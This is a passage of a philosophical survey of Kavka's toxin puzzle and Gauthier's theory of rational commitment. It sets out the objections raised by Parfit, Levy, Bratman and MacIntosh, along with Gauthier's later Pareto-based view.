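Gauthier softens these results by allowing people to commit themselves to policies. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may cost more than it brings in, even counting the effect on the firm's reputation. But the firm's officers have committed to the whole policy, so they should compare keeping to it with never having adopted it. If the policy has brought or will bring enough benefits elsewhere, they should retaliate.

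The same holds for risky assurances. A farmer who made the risky harvest bargain every year for ten years could expect a total of 8 × 8 = 64, against 50 for harvesting alone, so after one bad year she would still have reason to keep her word. But if she had only six good harvests in the first nine years and was unlucky again in the tenth, keeping her word would bring her total to 48, less than the 50 she would have had without the policy, so by the 1994 test she should default.

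Even if the donor doesn't pay, someone with a profitable policy of keeping such commitments despite bad luck should drink the toxin, because a day's illness is small compared with what the policy brings her. So Gauthier can extend his theory to risky cases only by accepting a milder version of the kind of result that made the 1984 rule hard to believe.

Gauthier rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. The expected benefit of making such a threat may outweigh the risk if the threat is very unlikely to fail. But if it did fail, carrying it out would harm her more than the policy had ever benefited her, so she would have no reason to do it. Because she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, either on its own or as part of a policy. Gauthier also suspects that people would have no use for threats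 if everyone were fully rational, since it may be rational to resist threats as a policy.

Gauthier thereby retracts the main conclusion of his 1984 paper. Rational deterrence, he writes, is "limited in ways that I have previously failed to recognize". Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, notes the change and places the new position closer to what he calls agent-irrationalism, Kavka's view that anyone who really intends nuclear retaliation must be irrational in some way. So by 1994 Gauthier agreed with Kavka that a fully rational agent can't intend to carry out a suicidal retaliation, but still disagreed with him about the toxin.

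### Does Gauthier's own theory defeat itself?

Gauthier had complained that the orthodox view defeats itself, because people who follow it can't make commitments that would benefit them. His own agent is now in a similar position, because she can't make a sincere apocalyptic threat even when it might save her from a serious misfortune. MacIntosh objects that the 1994 theory protects her from an unlikely disaster by exposing her to a certain one, since in the standard deterrence case her enemy will attack if she doesn't threaten.

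In the last section of his paper, Gauthier concedes that reasonable expectations about a course of action change over time, and that no account of reasons can guarantee that someone who acts on them will do best as judged from every point in her life. Someone who follows the 1984 rule does best as judged beforehand, but may later knowingly bring about a disaster. If she follows the 1994 test instead, she avoids that but has to forgo some good bets. In a footnote, he suggests that perhaps he should claim only that his account "minimizes the self-defeating effect of changing temporal perspectives".

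The concession weakens his case considerably. He had argued that it is a mistake to accept a self-defeating account of rationality when one that isn't self-defeating is available, but it now seems that no such account is available. He also can't prefer the 1994 test simply because it lets people make more of the commitments that would benefit them, since the 1984 rule lets them make even more. He gave up the 1984 rule because he thought an agent should take account of what she knows when she acts. A defender of the orthodox view can reply that at eight o'clock you know that refusing the toxin would be better for you than drinking it.

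Gauthier can answer that the maker of a failed threat has learned that her plan went wrong, whereas the toxin drinker learns in the morning that hers has worked. In Kavka's version of the puzzle, a plan that was worth adopting at midnight is still worth having adopted in the morning, and a follower of the orthodox view can't adopt it. Gauthier's complaint about that view therefore still applies to the toxin case, but he can no longer say that his own theory never gives rise to a similar complaint.

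### Parfit's coconut

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that Gauthier should have retreated further. He discusses dispositions, not single intentions, and he distinguishes three principles about when it is rational to act on one:

- **Principle A:** it is rational if you acquired the disposition because you reasonably believed that doing so would make your life go better.
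- **Principle B:** it is rational if you now have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make your life go better.
- **Principle C:** it is rational if you now have reason to believe that having the disposition is making your life go better.

Principle A resembles the 1984 rule and principle B resembles the 1994 test. Parfit tests them with a story in which you and a companion are on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. Your companion has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and hopes to make you his slave by regularly threatening to set it off. You can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and you manage it. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut.

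Principle A implies that you should refuse him the coconut and die, since you had good reason to become a person who ignores threats. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, writing "We are unmoved", but later changed his view. Principle B allows you to hand over the coconut, because you can now see that your disposition to ignore threats has not made your life go better.

But suppose you would have died some time ago if you hadn't learned to ignore threats, perhaps because you would have obeyed an order that proved fatal. In that case, acquiring the disposition made your life go better, so by principle B it is rational to refuse and be blown up. Parfit sees no reason to keep acting on a disposition that will now kill you merely because it once saved your life. To answer the objection that death is no great loss if the alternative is slavery, he adds that a rescue party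 has just landed on the beach and that you will soon be free if you give up the coconut.

Gauthier allows people to reconsider a commitment when their circumstances turn out significantly different from what they expected, so he could say that the rescue party changes the situation. But without the disposition you would already be dead, so by the 1994 test, too, you should keep the coconut, provided the extra time you have had was worth having. Gauthier also can't easily say that you should have adopted a more cautious disposition, such as ignoring threats except when that would be disastrous. That disposition might have protected you less well, and Parfit adds that if Gauthier allowed such exceptions for ignoring threats, he would have to allow them for keeping promises.

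Almost everyone would want the answer Principle C gives, because your disposition is about to kill you and is doing you no good. But Parfit thinks Gauthier can't accept it without undermining his own view. Being trustworthy benefits you while you are negotiating an agreement, because other people can see that you will keep it. Once they have done their part, it may only harm you. Unless you are negotiating another agreement at the same time, you would then do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break your promise.

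The toxin drinker is in the same position at eight o'clock. Her willingness to carry out her intention won her the money at midnight, and the money is now in the bank. She has no other offer to consider, so that willingness can now bring her only a day's illness. Principle C therefore gives her no reason to drink. If she accepts that principle at midnight and sees what follows from it, she can't form the intention by deliberating, and she gets nothing.

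MacIntosh reaches a similar conclusion without Parfit's principles, in what he calls the reversion problem. He argues that once an intention has had its effect on other people, the agent does best to go back to deliberating in the orthodox way. Vorobej made this point about threats, and MacIntosh extends it to assurances. Gauthier replied in correspondence that such a person's way of deliberating would not be the most advantageous, because other people would know her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that Gauthier has described a person who would avoid the problem, since her desires stay the same and now favour breaking the commitment.

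## Can the plan be rational and the drinking irrational?

Several of Gauthier's critics agree that intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is a better plan than forming no intention, because it leaves you with 99 instead of 0. They deny that this makes the drinking rational. On their view, it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, and the toxin puzzle may be an example of it.

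### Useful beliefs and true beliefs

Gauthier complains that people who accept the orthodox view do worse than they could. Parfit doubts this, because if becoming trustworthy would benefit a person more than anything else she could do, then on the orthodox view she should become trustworthy. She and Gauthier's agent should therefore want the same disposition. Parfit and Gauthier disagree only about whether she acts rationally when she later keeps a promise that is against her interests.

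Gauthier could answer that she can't acquire the disposition while she thinks it irrational to act on it. Parfit replies with a case that he names after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are useless and leaves. Until the drug wears off, you beat your children because you love them and burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. You could take the drug knowing in advance that you would act this way.

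Gauthier was willing to call even these crazy acts rational, since they came from a disposition it was rational to have. Parfit finds that very hard to believe. "Assure and Threaten" offers Gauthier a better answer, because the drugged father isn't carrying out an intention he formed by deliberating, whereas the toxin drinker is. Kavka's contract also forbids hypnosis and similar methods, so you have to form the intention by deciding to drink, and it is hard to see how you could decide to do something you thought irrational.

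Believing Gauthier's theory might make the decision possible, but a theory can be useful to believe without being true. As Parfit reads him, Gauthier originally started from the orthodox view and argued that, by its own standard, it is rational to give it up and accept his theory instead. Parfit reports the American philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that this argument doesn't support Gauthier's theory, whether or not the orthodox view is true. If the orthodox view is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two are incompatible. If the orthodox view is false, it doesn't matter what a person who followed it would end up believing.

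Gauthier later argued for his theory directly, without starting from the orthodox view. Parfit thinks this argument needs the premise that if it is in our interests to believe that certain acts are rational, that belief is true. But if a demon rewarded people for believing that they act rationally only if they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be in their interests and still be false. Gauthier had imagined a similar demon and agreed that the beliefs it rewarded could be false. Parfit concludes that Gauthier could at most claim to have found a "useful illusion".

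This is a good objection to the argument of *Morals by Agreement*, but it doesn't refute "Assure and Threaten", where Gauthier judges ways of deliberating, not beliefs, by their benefits. (Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and regretted not having considered Gauthier's most recent work.) But Kagan's dilemma can be adapted to the later argument. Gauthier has to explain why the effects of a way of deliberating settle whether it is rational. If he says that adopting it is an act, and that acts are rational when they have the best consequences, he is again relying on the view he rejects. He has to say instead that the standard comes straight from your aim, because you deliberate so that your life will go well and should judge your deliberation by how far it succeeds. That avoids the dilemma, but his opponents can reply that you also act so that your life will go well, and that you can judge your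 acts in the same way.

Parfit also answers Gauthier's charge that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. He says that the policy doesn't require the acts. To win the money you need only the intention, so the drinking is an unwelcome side effect. This description fits the drugged father better than the toxin drinker. The father never decides to burn his manuscripts, but you do decide at midnight to drink, and you couldn't decide that while regarding drinking as a side effect to avoid if possible. But this limits only what you can think at midnight. It leaves open whether you would be mistaken to think, at eight o'clock, that drinking is pointless.

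Parfit also doesn't think it a fault in the orthodox view that rationality can be a curse. Gauthier admits that having rational beliefs could be a curse too, if someone rewarded bad reasoning, and says that no theory could avoid this. Parfit replies that a theory could easily avoid it by counting reasoning as rational whenever it benefits the reasoner, but that this would be a worse theory. Gauthier's best answer is that beliefs have their own standard, truth, while single acts have no standard of their own.

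### Levy's parity argument

Levy accepts that it is rational to intend to drink. He first considers whether the intention might count as a promise to yourself, an argument Gauthier never explicitly makes. Levy thinks such a promise would create at most a practical obligation, because you made it only to get rich. Since its purpose was to serve your interests, it no longer binds you when refusing to drink serves them better.

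His main argument is about consistency:

1. Gauthier judges the plan to intend and drink by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan, which is to form no intention. It wins by 99 to 0.
2. By parity, we should judge the act of drinking by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative act, which is to refuse.
3. Refusing wins by 100 to 99.
4. So drinking is irrational, even though it is part of a rational plan.

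Gauthier has to say that the parts of the plan are rational because the plan is. If he said that the plan is rational because each part is, he would be assuming that drinking is rational. Levy thinks Gauthier then needs to explain why acts are exempt from the kind of comparison he applies to plans. Levy points out that even if people do better overall by sticking to good plans, some of those plans could still include irrational acts.

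Levy anticipates the charge that he is begging the question, and he makes two replies. The first is that Gauthier himself acknowledges rational irrationality. Levy cites three of Gauthier's papers for this, but in the pages he cites from "Assure and Threaten", Gauthier is describing an objector's position and arguing against it. Gauthier grants only that the position isn't formally inconsistent. Levy's second reply is that the parity principle commits Gauthier to rational irrationality whether he acknowledges it or not. But in the same pages Gauthier argues against applying that principle to acts, on the ground that acts have no standard comparable to truth. So Levy is wrong to say that Gauthier offers no reason for exempting acts, and if Levy uses parity as a premise, he does beg the question.

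Gauthier's treatment of policies also suggests that he never accepted parity. When he tells a firm to carry out a costly threat because its policy of making such threats has benefited it, he already judges the act by the policy it belongs to. He judges the whole course of action rather than the single act because he thinks your intentions determine what should be judged together. The intention you form at midnight covers the drinking, so he thinks you should assess the two as one.

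Levy can still presume parity until someone defeats it. At eight o'clock you have two options, you know what each will lead to, and your aim hasn't changed. It takes a strong argument to show that you shouldn't compare them. Gauthier argues that someone who is going to make the comparison can't win the money, but Levy could accept that as one of the misfortunes of being rational.

Andreou's 2016 article helps Gauthier a little. If even the most direct evaluation of an intentional act involves evaluating ways of deliberating, then Levy can't evaluate the drinking entirely apart from the deliberation that leads to it. But at eight o'clock you can also compare deliberation that ends in drinking with deliberation that ends in refusing, and the second leaves you with 100.

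Mele's 1996 critique of Gauthier and McClennen concerns the same step, from rationally forming an intention to rationally acting on it. Ted, the cursed character from Mele's earlier paper *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, is a useful test of this step because he can rationally form the intention to drink although he has no reason to drink. Gauthier can reply that Ted's intention persists because of the curse, whereas someone without a curse needs to believe that she will have sufficient reason to drink.

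### Bratman and the no-regret condition

The American philosopher Michael Bratman, best known for his theory of planning, agrees with Gauthier that a rational person doesn't decide everything afresh. He gives two reasons in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999, first published in 1998): we have limited time and attention for reasoning, and we can coordinate our activities only if we can predict what we will do. But he thinks you should not drink the toxin.

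Bratman discusses two principles. Under the first, the linking principle, you can't rationally decide now to do something later if you think you rationally should abandon that intention when the time comes. Under the second, the standard view, what you should do at any time depends on how you then rank the options still open to you. A sophisticated planner accepts both, so if she expects to prefer a second drink this evening, she can't rationally resolve to have only one. A strongly resolute planner keeps the linking principle but relies on the ranking she made when she formed the plan. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Bratman's worry about her is that she is more like a machine locked into its plan. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, describes the same worry as one about people who can't change their choices when their evaluations change.

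Bratman holds that even a planner acts at a particular time and controls only what happens from then on. At eight o'clock you can no longer affect whether you get the money. Gauthier asks you to act on a ranking of whole courses of action that began at midnight, but the only choice you have left is whether to make yourself ill.

Bratman doesn't simply return to the standard view, because that would make it rational to give in to many temptations. He adds a no-regret condition, which has two parts:

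- if you stick to the plan, you will be glad at the end that you did;
- if you abandon it, you will regret at the end that you did.

Suppose you decide to have only one glass of wine at dinner because you want to work afterwards. After the first glass you would rather have another and forget the work, but by the end of the evening you will again care more about the work. You will then be glad if you stopped and sorry if you didn't, so you should stop after one glass, even though you prefer another at the time.

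The toxin case fails both parts. If you drink, you won't be glad afterwards that you drank instead of refusing, because you would have had the money either way. If you refuse, you will have nothing to regret. The desire for a second glass is temporary, but at midnight you prefer not to be ill, and you will still prefer that when the day is over. You can foresee this at midnight, so by the linking principle you can't rationally decide to drink. Levy reports that Bratman had already concluded in a 1987 book that the prize gives you a reason only to cause yourself to have the intention, which he distinguished from a reason to intend to drink.

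Gauthier can reply that whether the drinker regrets drinking depends on what she compares her day with. If she compares it with the day she would have had without the intention, she will be very glad of the course she took. Bratman compares it with refusing to drink once the money has arrived, a comparison Gauthier rejects. Gauthier can also point out that Bratman's no-regret condition gives the farmer no reason to keep his word to his neighbour, since a farmer who has retired to Florida won't regret having defaulted. Bratman would need some other reason why the farmer should help, perhaps a moral one. That may be acceptable, but this farmer still couldn't give a sincere assurance on grounds of self-interest alone.

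Bratman compares Gauthier's theory with rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences. Gauthier similarly judges acts by ways of deliberating, and ways of deliberating by how well they make your life go. J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule-worship" because they would follow a rule even when they could see that breaking it would do more good. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman accepts a limited two-level theory designed to avoid this charge. It applies when a person leaves an intention alone out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it, and Bratman judges such habits by their results. The theory does not apply to someone who stands over the toxin at eight o'clock, fully aware of what she would gain by refusing.

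Comparing Gauthier to a rule utilitarian isn't quite fair to him. A rule utilitarian could often break the rule once without losing any of the good it had done, whereas the toxin drinker got her money only because she was someone who would not make an exception when the time came to drink. But by then she has the money, and Smart's question of why she should go on following the rule still applies.

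Bratman returned to Gauthier's theory, more sympathetically, in "The Interplay of Intention and Reason" (2013). The title is a phrase from the last sentence of "Assure and Threaten", where Gauthier hopes for a theory of how a person can "stand as my own guarantor", words he adapted from Nietzsche. Bratman also moved towards this concern with self-government in his own later work, basing the no-regret condition on an account of what it takes for a person to direct her own actions.

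### MacIntosh and changing what you want

MacIntosh argues that an agent does best to return to orthodox deliberation once her intention has had its effect, and he concludes from this reversion problem that Gauthier's theories end up approving exactly the same acts as the orthodox view. Gauthier changes how the agent deliberates but not her desires, and those desires still determine which intentions she should have. Before midnight they favour intending to drink, but once the money arrives they favour intending not to.

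He grants that someone who keeps an assurance can console herself that she is better off than if she had never given it. The toxin drinker has the same consolation, since she ends up with 99 instead of 0. But she also knows that she could have 100 by not drinking. MacIntosh finds it mysterious how a rational person could knowingly give up an advantage, whether she is keeping an assurance or carrying out a threat.

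His solution is that she should change her aims first. In a prisoner's dilemma, she should come to care more about keeping her promise than about her original goals. In the toxin puzzle, you would change your desires just before midnight, so that you want to drink the toxin, as you have undertaken to do, more than you want to avoid a day's illness. The change serves your old desires because it will win you the money. At eight o'clock you most want to drink, so drinking is rational even on the orthodox view. You have no reason to change back, because that would frustrate the desire you now have.

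Kavka's contract rules out hypnosis, but MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person wouldn't need it. Her desires would change by themselves, just as she comes to want the means to her ends or revises her beliefs when she gets new evidence. These comparisons aren't very convincing. Evidence bears on whether a belief is true, and a means is worth wanting because of what it leads to. The prize shows only that wanting to drink the toxin would be useful, much as a demon's reward for holding a belief shows only that the belief would be useful. MacIntosh can reply that, on the Humean view he shares with Gauthier, no desire is correct or incorrect in the way a belief is. Even so, his solution gives up Gauthier's distinctive claim that you should drink although you still want not to be ill.

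MacIntosh also argues that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose a person could deter an attack only by arranging to be brainwashed into making a threat. He says the theory implies both that she should do so, because she will be worse off otherwise, and that she should not, because she would acquire an intention that is irrational under the theory. But Gauthier says that a rational person can't knowingly form such an intention by deliberating. He doesn't say that she must avoid causing herself to have one, and his couch example suggests that he has no objection to useful arrangements made in advance. However, if a drug would make her willing to carry out an apocalyptic threat without changing her aims, it could be rational for her to take it, even though carrying out the threat would still fail the 1994 test. Gauthier would then have to accept rational irrationality for some threats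 while denying that the toxin puzzle is a case of it.

MacIntosh describes the 1994 theory as allowing assurances but not threats. That is accurate for single threats, but in his section on policies Gauthier expressly denies that his theory allows assurances and forbids threats. He excludes only apocalyptic threats from a rational policy. MacIntosh's conclusion about his main example, a single nuclear confrontation, still stands because the confrontation would be apocalyptic. The reversion problem doesn't depend on MacIntosh's reading of threats, since it also arises for assurances. A policy would postpone the problem for as long as the agent expected to benefit further from being known to keep her commitments, but not beyond the last occasion.

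### Explaining why people fail to intend

If Gauthier is wrong about the drinking, his critics still have to explain why an ordinary person can't form the intention. A popular explanation, according to Rudy-Hiller, is that a reason for forming an intention must also be a reason for doing the act, and the money isn't a reason to drink. Rudy-Hiller instead appeals to motivating reasons, the considerations that would explain why someone acted, whether or not they justified the act. An ordinary person who thinks about tomorrow can't find anything that would move her to drink once she has the money, so she can't form the intention by deliberating, though Ted is an exception because of his curse.

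This account explains the failure without assuming Gauthier's theory or settling what would justify drinking. It also seems that someone who sincerely accepted the theory could win the money even if the theory were false. She would expect to drink because she believed it rational to complete the best course of action open to her. That belief would explain her drinking whether or not it was true, so her success would not be evidence for Gauthier's theory.

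### "Twenty-Five On"

Gauthier changed his general theory of rationality in "Twenty-Five On" (2013), his article looking back on *Morals by Agreement*. As Hurley explains in a review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, Gauthier rejected the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing" and replaced it with a theory based on Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Gauthier held that when people interact, each should follow a strategy that, together with the others' strategies, leaves everyone better off than if each made the best reply to what the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, they should cooperate and get 2 points each rather than defect and get 1 each. Gauthier no longer had to present cooperation as a constrained way of maximizing one's own utility.

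This makes the case for helping the neighbour more direct, but not the case for drinking the toxin. The billionaire gains nothing if you drink, so once he has paid, refusing makes you better off by 1 and him no worse off. On a simple test of Pareto-optimality, refusing is better. Gauthier could reply that you can't plan at midnight to take the money and refuse, but that reply comes from his 1994 argument about courses of action, and the new theory doesn't strengthen it.

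In a late essay that Hurley quotes, Gauthier still says that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they direct us overall, which is the part of his earlier theory that matters most for the toxin puzzle. In the same essay, he compares morality with friendship. A person gets the benefits of friendship only if she acts for her friend's sake, not for the benefits. Gauthier's toxin drinker likewise gets the money only if she is willing to act for a reason other than what drinking will bring her. But friends share a practice that gives them reasons to act, and the billionaire's offer creates no such practice.
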